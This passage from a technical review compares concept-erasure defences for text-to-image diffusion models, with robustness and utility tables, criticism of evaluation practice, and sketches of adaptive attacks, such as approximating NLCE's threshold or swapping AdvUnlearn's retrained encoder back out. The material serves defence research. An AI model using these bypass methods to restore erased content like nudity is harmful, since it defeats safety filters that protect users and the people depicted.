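The proof compares $e'$ with the ideal embedding of the same prompt without the concept. It assumes that subtracting the correct amount would land within a distance $\xi$ of the ideal, and that $\hat\rho$ is wrong by at most $d$. It also assumes that the measure of how much concept remains, $g$, changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance. Since $g$ is zero for the ideal embedding,

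$$g(e')\le\lambda\,(\xi+d\,\lVert\Delta\rVert) .$$

If the right-hand side is below a chosen safety level, the remaining concept is too. Unlike the certificate, this bound applies individually to each prompt that meets the assumptions, including untested ones. An adversarial prompt is likely to violate them, since an attacker can search for wording that restores the concept while keeping $\hat\rho$ close to zero. The error $d$ is then large, so the bound guarantees nothing for the prompts that matter most.

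## What robustness costs in image quality and other concepts

A model that produced only noise would have an attack success rate of zero, and some published models are almost that damaged. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested models edited with EraseDiff and ScissorHands, two methods that retrain the network's weights. UnlearnDiffAtk brought back nudity on only 2.1% of prompts for EraseDiff, the lowest rate of any defence tested, and 7.0% for ScissorHands. But the EraseDiff model had an FID of 233 and the ScissorHands model 129, compared with 16.7 for the original, and each model's pictures looked much the same for every prompt.

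The damage also depends on the target concept. When EraseDiff erased churches, its FID was 17.5, but the attack succeeded on 52% of prompts. A robustness figure therefore needs a utility figure from the same edited model, since the method's utility may be very different when it erases another concept.

### The trade-off in AdvUnlearn

AdvUnlearn dates from 2024 and later defences have overtaken it on several tests. It is still a useful case because Zhang and colleagues published results for many intermediate versions. Its training problem has two levels:

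$$\min_\theta\ \ell(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{with}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'}\ \lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,e,t)\rVert_2^2 .$$

The inner level runs P4D's search on the current weights, with the concept's name $e$ as the original model's prompt. The outer level trains the model against the prompt $c^*$ that the search finds. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program puts a random embedding in front of the concept's name, adjusts the embedding for 30 steps and then updates the weights once.

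Zhang and colleagues first used the ESD loss alone for the outer level and trained the U-Net. This made the model more robust than plain ESD, but its pictures became much worse. They then added a second term to protect other content:

$$\ell(\theta,c^*)=L_{\mathrm{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{r\in R}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,r,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,r,t)\rVert_2^2 .$$

$R$ is a set of 243 retained prompts of the form "a photo of" followed by an object's name. For each prompt, the edited model should predict the same noise as the original. A language model first removes any prompts related to the target concept, since retaining them would counteract the erasure. The weight $\gamma$, which is 0.3 for nudity, sets how strongly training protects the retained prompts.

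The extra term restored most of the image quality but removed much of the robustness. Zhang and colleagues then trained the text encoder instead of the U-Net, with far better results. The table shows their figures for nudity, with the success rates of the UnlearnDiffAtk attack. SPM adds small adapters to the U-Net.

| Method | Part of the model edited | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
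| Original model | – | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| SPM | U-Net | 91.55% | 17.48 | 0.310 |
| UCE | U-Net | 79.58% | 17.10 | 0.309 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 | – |
| ESD with adversarial prompts | U-Net | 43.48% | 26.48 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| SalUn | U-Net | 11.27% | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 | – |

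One defence dominates another on ASR and FID if it is no worse on either measure and better on at least one, so someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose the dominated defence. AdvUnlearn on the text encoder dominates both adversarially trained versions of the U-Net, and UCE dominates SPM.

The other erased models trade image quality for robustness. Moving from ESD to AdvUnlearn on the text encoder lowers the attack success rate by 52 percentage points and raises the FID by 1.16, which most developers would probably accept. Training the text encoder with ESD lowers the rate by another 18 points but raises the FID by 40. Which model is best depends on how much damage the developer will tolerate.

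A defence's measured loss of utility also depends on the metric. Zhang and colleagues write that AdvUnlearn has significantly better FID and CLIP scores than SalUn. This is true of FID, but the CLIP scores are close, at 0.290 for AdvUnlearn and 0.287 for SalUn. The original model scores 0.311, so AdvUnlearn has lost almost as much on CLIP as SalUn, which is more robust.

The choice of retained prompts also had a large effect on robustness. The attack success rate was 51.4% with unfiltered object names from ImageNet, 45.1% with filtered ImageNet names, 38.0% with unfiltered names from COCO, and the published 21.1% with filtered COCO names. The CLIP score fell at each step, from 0.301 to 0.290, so some of the gain in robustness required a weaker match between pictures and prompts. FID stayed between 18.9 and 19.3, but the FID test uses COCO captions, which favours a model trained to protect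 COCO objects.

AdvUnlearn lost much less image quality when erasing styles and objects. For Van Gogh's style, it did better than ESD on both robustness and image quality, with an attack success rate of 2% and an FID of 16.96, compared with 36% and 18.71 for ESD. For churches, it matched ScissorHands' attack success rate of 6%, with an FID of 18.06 instead of 68.02.

A retrained text encoder can also be moved to another generator, but its robustness and effect on image quality have to be measured again there. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closely related to 1.4, the AdvUnlearn encoder reduced the success rate for nudity from 95.7% to 16.2%. In DreamShaper, a customised version of Stable Diffusion, the rate fell only from 90.1% to 61.3%, while the FID rose from 23.0 to 27.4.

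### What other attacks found

The 21.13% applies only to UnlearnDiffAtk. Zhang and colleagues also ran concept inversion, which learns an embedding, and the token search PEZ.

| Attack on AdvUnlearn | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | Tench | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 3.52% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 21.13% | 2% | 6% | 14% | 4% | 8% |
| Concept inversion | 39.44% | 28% | 36% | 48% | 24% | 44% |

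The choice of attack changes the success rate for nudity by a factor of eleven. When the erased concept is churches, UnlearnDiffAtk almost never succeeds against AdvUnlearn, but concept inversion succeeds in more than a third of cases.

Zhang and colleagues chose UnlearnDiffAtk as their main test because the defence is trained with P4D's objective and has not seen UnlearnDiffAtk. P4D succeeded slightly less often than UnlearnDiffAtk, at 19.72%, but the difference is two prompts out of 142. The two attacks also have closely related objectives, so UnlearnDiffAtk is a weak test of how the defence handles unfamiliar attacks.

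Later papers retested AdvUnlearn on nudity. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline for an adversarially trained defence, and *UnHype* (2026) used it as a baseline for a different kind of unlearning method. *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) included concept inversion in its tests. The original model's rate is in brackets where the paper gives one.

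| Tested by | Plain prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Concept inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | – | 21.1% (100%) | – | 39.4% |
| Yin and colleagues | 7.8% (92.3%) | not rerun | 16.9% (100%) | – |
| *UnHype* | 1.1% (74.7%) | 3.4% (90.3%) | 0% (90.5%) | – |
| Kim, Lee and colleagues | 23.6% (35.2%) | 1.2% (39.5%) | 0% (56.5%) | 65.5% (56.8%) |

The later tests broadly confirm that AdvUnlearn resists attacks through the text prompt, but concept inversion produced nudity more often in the erased model than in the original. The gap between the two kinds of attack is even wider for tench, where Kim, Lee and colleagues report success rates of 2% under UnlearnDiffAtk and 95.2% under concept inversion. Zhang and colleagues had measured 24% for concept inversion on the same object. Kim, Lee and colleagues count an image as a tench if that label is among the classifier's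 top three, and the two teams may also have trained their embeddings differently.

The 23.6% rate for AdvUnlearn on plain prompts, in the last row, looks wrong. It would mean that AdvUnlearn suppresses nudity far worse than ESD, which scores 3.2% in the same test. But on the full I2P list, Kim, Lee and colleagues found 35 exposed body parts in images from AdvUnlearn and 80 in images from ESD.

### Why everyday captions hide local damage

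FID and CLIP score are averages over thousands of captions, usually from COCO, which describe everyday scenes. Damage to a few kinds of content almost disappears in such averages. Suppose that erasure spoils a share $q$ of the test images and shifts their Inception features by an average of $\delta$. If the generated and real images had the same mean features before the edit, the mean term in FID becomes

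$$\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2=q^2\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 .$$

A shift that would add 100 points to the mean term of FID if it affected every image adds only 0.01 if it affects 1% of them. The covariance term also shrinks quickly when the affected fraction $q$ is small. The CLIP score is similarly insensitive to damage limited to a few captions. If the score for 1% of captions dropped from 0.31 to 0.18, about as low as EraseDiff's average for nudity, the overall score would fall by only 0.0013.

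After AdvUnlearn erased tench, Kim, Lee and colleagues measured an FID of 14.26, compared with 14.12 for the original model, and the CLIP score fell by only 0.004. But when they prompted the model for freshwater, where tench live, CLIP detected freshwater in 66% of images, down from 95%.

In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) measure utility at two levels. The general test uses 5,000 COCO captions. The same-domain test uses concepts of the same kind as the target, such as 50 other celebrities when the target is Barack Obama. They compare the erased model's images with the original model's rather than with photographs, using CMMD, a distance based on CLIP features. They conclude that existing methods can preserve everyday content, but preserving concepts closely related to the target remains unsolved.

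### Related concepts and attributes

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces the SEE benchmark to measure this kind of damage. It uses 79 everyday objects from COCO in 11 broader categories, such as vehicles and furniture. Each prompt names an object and may add a size, a colour and a material. Each attribute has three options or can be left out, so every object has $4^3=64$ prompts, for a total of 5,056.

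They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images per prompt. CLIP and three visual question-answering models then checked whether the object was present. Erasing "car" should also remove "small red car" but leave "bus" and "fork". The table gives the CLIP results.

| Method | Erased concepts still present | Other concepts still present |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.7% | 92.2% |
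| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |

All six methods lost at least 25 percentage points on concepts they should have left alone. The losses were greatest for concepts close to the target. For example, models with "blue couch" erased could no longer generate a blue chair. AdvUnlearn lost 37 points, far more than its FID on COCO captions would suggest. Part of this gap may come from SEE's unusual combinations of attributes, such as wooden cars, which everyday captions rarely mention.

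RECE dominates AdvUnlearn in this table, though only by a few points. The prompts are not adversarial, so the results measure suppression and side effects, not robustness. Saha and colleagues ran every method at its default settings, and the ranking could have been different with weaker or stronger versions of each.

After AdvUnlearn erased the category "vehicle", 93.2% of images generated from prompts for particular vehicles still showed one, compared with 95.7% for the original model. The rate was above 80% for nine of the eleven erased categories. An erasure method can therefore damage concepts related to a specific target and still fail to remove most of a broad one.

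Another test erased an object, such as a couch, and then used prompts such as "a blue couch and a potted plant". In the original model, the second object wrongly took on the first object's attribute in 35.0% of images. This rose to 52.1% with UCE, 60.0% with AdvUnlearn and 61.1% with SPM. Saha and colleagues found that when the couch disappears, the network's attention to the word "blue" tends to move to the plant. A test that only checked for a plant would count these blue plants as successes.

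Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, chose related concepts more selectively for their benchmark, EraseBench. They used language models to find concepts likely to be entangled with the target, then grouped them by type of relationship. Some pairs look alike, have similar artistic styles or are often mentioned together, and in others one concept is a special case of the other. They measured how much erasure damaged these related concepts, which they call ripple effects, and collected human preferences for some of the images. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a broader move in the field from generic prompts to tests of near neighbours, combinations of concepts and paraphrases.

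SEE compares many objects under the same conditions, whereas EraseBench concentrates on the relationships most likely to cause trouble. A loss measured on EraseBench therefore does not estimate the average damage to all other concepts.

### Concepts that appear alongside the target

SEE leaves out COCO's "person" category, so it can't detect whether erasing nudity also suppresses people, one of the most important side effects. Pictures of nudity always contain people, so a method that learns from the concept's name or pictures may suppress both nudity and people. Kim, Lee and colleagues call harmless concepts that appear alongside the erased one "co-occurring associated retained concepts", or CARE.

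They chose one such concept for each target: "person" for nudity, "stars" for Van Gogh's style and "freshwater" for tench. Their prompts name only the harmless concept, for example by asking for a portrait of a person from a particular angle. CLIP then compares each image with the concept's name and 80 unrelated object names. The CARE score is the share of images for which the concept's name ranks first. Across the methods and targets, this score had a correlation of 0.905 with the share of images in which people saw the concept.

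| Method | Person (nudity erased) | Stars (Van Gogh erased) | Freshwater (tench erased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.05 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

STEREO never produced nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk or Ring-A-Bell in this study, but it produced a recognisable person in only 11% of portraits. Some of the others contained people too distorted for CLIP to recognise. For images of people, STEREO is like the noise generator, since a model that can't draw people can't draw nude people either. The attacks' zero success rate therefore doesn't show that STEREO can separate nudity from people.

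AdvUnlearn's filter may have contributed to its low score for "person". For nudity, AdvUnlearn instructs the language model to remove retained prompts likely to produce sensitive pictures, including some about clothing or body parts. If the filter also removed most prompts about people, nothing in the loss would have preserved the image generator's ability to depict them.

This damage is avoidable. ReCARE, a defence by Kim, Lee and colleagues, collects words that commonly go with the target, removes the harmful ones and trains the model to preserve the rest. It scored 0.94 for "person", and concept inversion succeeded against it in 11.1% of cases, compared with 19.6% for STEREO. But the same team designed the score, so an independent test would be more convincing.

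Some of the paper's results also conflict. When SigLIP replaced CLIP as the image-text model used for scoring, AdvUnlearn's score for "person" rose to 0.80, the highest of all the methods, yet the paper describes AdvUnlearn as still the weakest under SigLIP. The 0.80 may be a misprint for 0.08. If it is correct, the finding about AdvUnlearn depends heavily on which model is used for scoring.

### Comparing defences at equal utility

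Most defences have a setting for the strength of the erasure, such as $\eta$ in ESD or $\gamma$ in AdvUnlearn, so each method can produce a range of models. If a comparison uses only one model from each method, the results may depend more on how the designers chose the settings than on the methods themselves.

To compare the methods, a tester applies each one at several strengths, from barely suppressing the concept to visibly damaging other content. The tester then attacks every version under the same budget, measures its utility, and plots attack success rate against utility, with one curve per method. If one method's curve lies below another's everywhere, it is more robust at every level of utility. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much damage is acceptable.

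Published results allow a rough comparison of AdvUnlearn and ESD at similar utility. When Zhang and colleagues raised AdvUnlearn's $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 for nudity, the attack success rate rose from 13.2% to 36.6% and the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300. At the highest setting, AdvUnlearn had almost the same CLIP score as ESD (0.302), but attacks succeeded half as often (36.6% against 73.2%). AdvUnlearn is still clearly better than ESD at similar utility, but by less than its published attack success rate of 21.1% suggests.

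SalUn, however, does better than AdvUnlearn when the two are compared at the same CLIP score. SalUn's score of 0.287 lies between AdvUnlearn's scores at $\gamma=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.3$. Linear interpolation gives AdvUnlearn an attack success rate of about 18% at that score, compared with SalUn's 11%. AdvUnlearn would probably still be far ahead by FID, but Zhang and colleagues report only CLIP scores for the different values of $\gamma$. The comparisons with ESD and SalUn are also limited because each of those methods has only one model here, while AdvUnlearn has several.

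Chatthee and colleagues plot such curves in full, varying the strength of every baseline that has a strength setting. They also hide the concepts in the utility test from all the methods during training, so a defence cannot do well simply because it had a list of what to protect. However, their curves measure how often ordinary prompts still produce the concept, so they compare suppression at equal utility, not robustness. The researchers test resistance to attacks separately, and only for nudity.

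A curve also needs repeated training runs. Kim, Lee and colleagues varied the weight that ReCARE gives to preserving other concepts. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.25 should have improved preservation and somewhat reduced robustness. Robustness did fall, with the success rate of concept inversion rising from 11.1% to 15.9%, but FID and the CARE score also got slightly worse. This may be chance variation between runs, which a curve with one run per setting can't separate from a real effect.

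Some researchers combine robustness and utility into a single score instead. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, propose the Balanced Erasure Utility Score, or BEUS:

$$A=1-\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{100},\qquad F=\frac{1}{1+\log(1+\mathrm{FID})},\qquad \mathrm{BEUS}=\frac{2AF}{A+F} .$$

The harmonic mean is meant to penalise a model that does badly on either measure, but the logarithm compresses large differences in FID. When calculated with natural logarithms from the nudity results of Zhang and colleagues, the score is 0.38 for AdvUnlearn, 0.27 for EraseDiff and 0.26 for ESD. EraseDiff ranks above ESD even though its FID is 233 and its pictures hardly depend on the prompt.

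Kim, Lee and colleagues use another combined score, based on the area of a chart with axes for robustness, utility and CARE. For nudity, the original model, which has no defence, scores 0.56, the same as AGE and higher than ESD's 0.49. Both formulas fix in advance how much damage a given gain in robustness is worth, whereas a curve lets the developer decide.

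## Comparing defences tested under different conditions

Papers on new defences usually include ESD as a baseline, so the published attack success rates against it for nudity offer a simple check on whether results from different papers can be compared. Under UnlearnDiffAtk alone, these rates range from 3.7% to 95.8%.

### One defence in four papers

The best-known figure for ESD is 73.24% (104 of 142 prompts), which Zhang and colleagues reported in the AdvUnlearn paper. In the certification paper of September 2026, Mansi and colleagues report much lower rates for ESD on SD-Turbo, averaged over hate, sexual content and violence: 5.0% under MMA-Diffusion, 17.8% under P4D and 19.4% under Ring-A-Bell.

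Results from two other 2026 papers differ even more. Kim and colleagues, who developed ReCARE, measured 3.70% for ESD under UnlearnDiffAtk. Moon, Jun and colleagues measured 95.8% under the same attack in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, which introduces CASE, a closed-form defence.

The first table lists the test conditions, and the second lists the results. A dash in the first table marks a condition that is not given in the main text of the paper.

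| Tested by | Base model | Test prompts | Detector | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | From I2P | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | From I2P, with a nudity score above 50% | NudeNet, threshold 0.75, intimate body parts only | 40 iterations and 5 tokens for UnlearnDiffAtk |
| Moon and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | From the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark for ordinary prompts | NudeNet | – |
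| Mansi and colleagues | SD-Turbo | From CoProV2, in three categories | – | 3,000 steps for P4D, 200 for MMA-Diffusion, 100 generations for Ring-A-Bell |

| Attack on ESD | Zhang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Moon and colleagues | Mansi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.2% | 15.2% | – |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 73.2% | 3.7% | 95.8% | – |
| P4D | – | – | – | 17.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | – | 6.5% | 24.9% | 19.4% |
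| MMA-Diffusion | – | – | 62.0% | 5.0% |
| Concept inversion | – | 53.4% | 64.1% | – |
| Added noise | – | – | 43.3% | – |

Some of the differences would take little work to remove. Mansi and colleagues could publish results for the three categories separately. Until then, P4D's average of 17.8% means that its rate for sexual content could be anywhere from 0% to 53.4%, because the other two categories could account for all the successes or for none. Even 53.4% is below the 69.7% that P4D reached against ESD in the original UnlearnDiffAtk tests, so averaging can't explain the whole gap. Researchers who kept their images could also score them again with the same detector and threshold.

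Other differences require a rerun with shared prompts, seeds and budgets. Dividing each result by the undefended model's rate is a poor substitute, because it only narrows the gap between the AdvUnlearn and ReCARE papers from twentyfold to eightfold. The undefended rate is 100% in the AdvUnlearn paper, so 73% of the nudity remains after erasure. In the ReCARE paper it is 39.5%, so about 9% remains.

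The name "ESD" can also refer to different models. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, list ESD-x and ESD-u separately, whereas Moon and colleagues write only "ESD". The variant matters because ESD-u resisted Ring-A-Bell far better than ESD-x in tests by Chen and colleagues. Researchers could remove the ambiguity by sharing the checkpoint they tested.

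Rerunning the tests can't remove the difference in base model. SD-Turbo generates an image in a few steps, and an ESD edit of SD-Turbo is a different network from an ESD edit of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Researchers can test every defence on both generators, but the two comparisons may rank the defences differently.

### Where comparisons go wrong

Rerunning a baseline takes time, so researchers sometimes reuse a published figure. Yin and colleagues, for example, ran Ring-A-Bell on AdvUnlearn themselves but did not rerun UnlearnDiffAtk. Reusing a figure can greatly distort a comparison. When Kim and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk themselves, they measured 3.70% for ESD, 1.23% for AdvUnlearn and 0% for ReCARE. If they had copied the published figures of 73.24% for ESD and 21.13% for AdvUnlearn, ReCARE would have appeared to beat ESD by 73 percentage points and AdvUnlearn by 21.

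Reused figures can be hard to spot. For churches, the AdvUnlearn paper gives attack success rates of 60% for ESD and 96% for Forget-Me-Not, the same as in the earlier UnlearnDiffAtk paper, while the figures for nudity and Van Gogh differ by a few points between the two papers. The church figures could have been copied, or they could come from new tests that gave the same results, and readers could tell which if the table included a note.

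A defence can also do well because the test uses the kind of input the defence was built to handle. Receler trains on adversarial prompts and resisted those far better than learned embeddings or inverted latents. ReCARE trains on embeddings found by textual inversion, and concept inversion, the most successful attack tested against it, finds embeddings the same way. Concept inversion's 11.14% success rate is valid for that attack, but Kim and colleagues did not test ReCARE with inverted latents, added noise or fine-tuning.

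Utility tests have the same weakness. CASE needs a list of concepts to protect. When Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu, they listed nine other cartoon and game characters, and the retention score measured how often the model could still draw those nine. They don't say whether they gave the same list to UCE, which can also protect chosen concepts. After UCE erased Picasso's style, a detector recognised the other nine styles in only 4.9% of images, compared with 64.3% for the original model. A missing or unsuitable list could explain much of that loss.

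Attack prompts prepared without the model under test may rarely produce the erased concept even when the model has no defence. Moon and colleagues used 1,000 Ring-A-Bell prompts for each concept. Those for Buzz Lightyear produced him in only 4.2% of images from the undefended model, whereas ordinary prompts produced him in 86.9%. Every defence therefore looks robust against these attack prompts. CURE, another closed-form method, had an attack success rate of 2.3%, yet it still produced him for 42.2% of ordinary prompts.

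Missing attacks can make a newer generator look better protected. P4D's code doesn't run on SDXL-Turbo, which has two text encoders. On SD-Turbo, P4D was the most successful of the three attacks in six of the 18 combinations of erasure method and concept type that Mansi and colleagues tested. Against artistic styles erased with MACE, it succeeded in 50.2% of cases, twice the rate of the next-best attack. The highest rate for MACE on SDXL-Turbo is 10.8%, but only two attacks were run on that generator. P4D's objective doesn't require a single text encoder, so the code could be rewritten to support two. For now, comparisons between the two generators should use only the attacks that ran on both.

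Untuned baselines can also make a comparison unfair. Shi and colleagues compare their defence, NLCE, with GLoCE, which uses a gate to apply its edit only where the target concept appears. On GLoCE's own celebrity benchmark, a classifier recognised the erased person in at most 1.3% of GLoCE's images, but for two flowers and two dog breeds, GLoCE left the target recognisable in 28% to 92% of images. Testing several gate settings would show whether GLoCE is unsuited to such fine distinctions or needs different settings for them.

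New defences often get more tuning than the defences they are compared with. Kim and colleagues tried three values for each of three settings that control which words ReCARE preserves. The published attack success rate of 11.14% for concept inversion is the lowest result in all three searches, and the other six results lie between 12.95% and 15.36%. They chose the number of clusters partly because it gave a low success rate for the same attack they used in the final comparison. ReCARE would still beat STEREO's 19.55% with any of these values, but its margin on new test prompts would probably be smaller than published.

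Finally, an average can hide the most damaging attack. Moon and colleagues summarise each defence with a harmonic mean:

$$H=\frac{4}{\dfrac{1}{1-T}+\dfrac{1}{R}+\dfrac{1}{1-A}+\dfrac{1}{e^{-\mathrm{FID}/20}}} .$$

$T$ is the share of ordinary prompts that still produce the target, $R$ is the retention score and $A$ is the success rate of Ring-A-Bell. The paper also reports four other attacks on nudity, but the score doesn't include them. The last column of the table shows $H$ recalculated with $A$ set to the highest of the five success rates.

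| Defence | Published $H$ | Most successful attack | Recalculated $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 0.61 | UnlearnDiffAtk, 34.7% | 0.56 |
| UCE | 0.59 | UnlearnDiffAtk, 99.2% | 0.03 |
| SAFREE | 0.54 | MMA-Diffusion, 86.0% | 0.30 |
| CURE | 0.53 | UnlearnDiffAtk, 98.3% | 0.06 |
| Receler | 0.52 | UnlearnDiffAtk, 93.2% | 0.19 |
| AdaVD | 0.46 | UnlearnDiffAtk, 100% | 0.00 |
| MACE | 0.32 | UnlearnDiffAtk, 83.1% | 0.23 |
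| ESD | 0.31 | UnlearnDiffAtk, 95.8% | 0.11 |

UCE drops from a close second to second from last. CASE stays first with a much larger lead, so the published score understates its advantage. The undefended model's published score is 0.45, higher than the scores of ESD and MACE, which is another reason not to read $H$ as a measure of robustness.

### What happened with image classifiers

Research on image classifiers had similar problems earlier. An attacker makes small changes to a photo so that the classifier mislabels it, and a defence tries to prevent this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on misleading or unusable gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

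They adapted the attack to whatever was blocking the gradient. If a defence included a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, they kept the step when running the model but replaced it with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients. If a defence was randomised, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) recommends stating the threat model, designing attacks against the particular defence and checking that the attacks behave sensibly. For example, a larger attack budget should not reduce the success rate, and an attack with access to the weights should do at least as well as one without.

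This advice didn't solve the problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more published defences. Most of the designers had tried to test adaptively, but their attacks didn't target the part of the defence that mattered. No single attack worked against all thirteen, and the successful ones were often simpler than those in the original papers.

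RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in 2020, standardises the comparison by running the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every submitted classifier. It also keeps the models available for download. It restricts defences that would make these attacks unreliable, such as randomised ones, and accepts results from adaptive attacks when they lower a model's score.

Comparing attacks that use the model's weights with attacks that don't is easy for erased models, and it helps to explain the low figure for ESD. In the ReCARE paper, UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the weights, produced nudity in the undefended model for 39.5% of prompts, while Ring-A-Bell, which doesn't, reached 56.5%. Ring-A-Bell also did slightly better against ESD. The 3.70% figure is therefore probably due more to a weak search by the attack than to a strong defence.

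The weakness seems specific to nudity. For tench, Kim and colleagues measured 40% for ESD under UnlearnDiffAtk, close to the 36% reported in the attack's original paper.

ESD's results in the certification paper narrowly fail the same check, with 19.4% for Ring-A-Bell and 17.8% for P4D. The CASE results pass it easily, with 24.9% for Ring-A-Bell and 95.8% for UnlearnDiffAtk.

### Adaptive tests of erased models

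An adaptive attack changes its objective or search method to suit the defence, which UnlearnDiffAtk does not do. This matters for defences such as NLCE, which works at inference time in three stages. It first weakens the directions linked to the target concept in the cross-attention layers. It then uses the network's attention to find regions of the image where traces of the target remain, and reduces the attention there. Finally, it sets the features in those regions to zero wherever the attention exceeds a threshold.

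That threshold works like the rounding step in the older classifier defences. A tiny change to the prompt usually leaves the set of erased regions unchanged, so the attacker can't use the gradient to find a way around the erasure. An adaptive tester would use a smooth approximation of the threshold during the search and restore the real one for the final test. Chin and colleagues did something similar when they switched off SLD's guidance during P4D's search.

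When NLCE has several concepts to erase, it activates the edit for a concept only if it finds matching words or a sufficiently similar embedding in the prompt. The attacker's objective should then include staying below that similarity threshold. An ordinary description that leaves out the concept's name might be enough. These are predictions from NLCE's design, since the main experiments by Shi and colleagues include no attacks.

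Because AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder, the tester should repeat the Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion searches with the retrained encoder instead of the public one. Zhang and colleagues present their encoder as a plug-in for other generators, and it is as easy to remove as to install. Someone who has downloaded the model can therefore skip these searches and put back the public encoder, which restores Stable Diffusion 1.4 exactly because AdvUnlearn leaves the U-Net unchanged. AdvUnlearn's 21.13% applies only to attackers who can't replace the encoder.

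With CASE, an adaptive tester would start from the edit itself. Moon and colleagues run the original model on prompts for the target and for the concepts to protect, and record the activations in each cross-attention layer. From these they calculate two projections, $P_F$ onto the main directions of the target and $P_R$ onto those of the protected concepts. They then multiply the layer's key and value matrices by

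$$E=I-P_F(I-P_R) .$$

Any vector composed only of protected directions passes through $E$ unchanged. If the target shares some of those directions, part of its signal survives, and an attack could search for prompts that rely on that part. For nudity, CASE protects no concepts, but the directions in $P_F$ account for only 95% of the variation in the recorded activations, and an attack could exploit the rest.

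Moon et al. and Kim et al. both optimise attacks against the erased models, which is a much better test than a fixed list of prompts. But neither paper includes an attack designed around its own defence, and the tests of AVCE and TRuST don't either. Older work has clearer examples of adaptive testing, such as P4D's search without SLD's guidance and the versions of concept inversion adapted to SLD and negative prompting.

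### What recent papers report

Four papers from 2026 show how widely practice still varies.

| Paper | Text attacks | Embedding attack | Noise attack | Undefended model tested under the same attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (NLCE), March | None in the main experiments | None | None | – |
| Moon and colleagues (CASE), May | Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiffAtk, MMA-Diffusion | Concept inversion | Added noise | Ring-A-Bell only |
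| Kim and colleagues (ReCARE), June | Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion | None | Yes |
| Mansi and colleagues (certification), September | Ring-A-Bell, P4D, MMA-Diffusion | None | None | No |

Shi and colleagues call NLCE robust in the sense that it works for several kinds of concept. To test it on nudity, they ran the ordinary I2P prompts and counted NudeNet detections at a threshold of 0.6. Those counts are not comparable with the ones in the ReCARE paper, which uses a threshold of 0.75.

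The CASE paper has the broadest set of attacks and reports them side by side, which exposes weaknesses that a single attack would miss. Against AdaVD, which adjusts the cross-attention values during generation, MMA-Diffusion succeeded in 16% of cases and UnlearnDiffAtk in 100%. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 83.1% of cases against both MACE and SAFREE, but concept inversion succeeded in 78.9% against MACE and 22.5% against SAFREE.

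Moon and colleagues don't give the number of test cases for these attacks, but their percentages are consistent with 118 cases for UnlearnDiffAtk, 50 for MMA-Diffusion, 142 for concept inversion and 30 for added noise. If so, CASE's 3.3% under added noise is one successful attack in 30, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 17%, and its lead over MACE under MMA-Diffusion is two cases out of 50. CASE is clearly more robust than UCE or CURE in these tests, but its advantage over the closest competitor on some attacks could be due to chance. Moon and colleagues tested their method on SDXL and Flux only with ordinary prompts, so the robustness results don't extend to those generators.

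Kim and colleagues give more detail, including the detector's threshold and which body parts count. They state that both prompt attacks used 95 prompts, but the published percentages fit 81 prompts for UnlearnDiffAtk and 92 for Ring-A-Bell. If those counts are right, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on three of 81 prompts for ESD and on none for STEREO or ReCARE. The difference between ESD and ReCARE is not statistically significant under this attack (McNemar's test, p = 0.25), even though concept inversion breaks ESD in more than half of cases.

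### A protocol for a fair comparison

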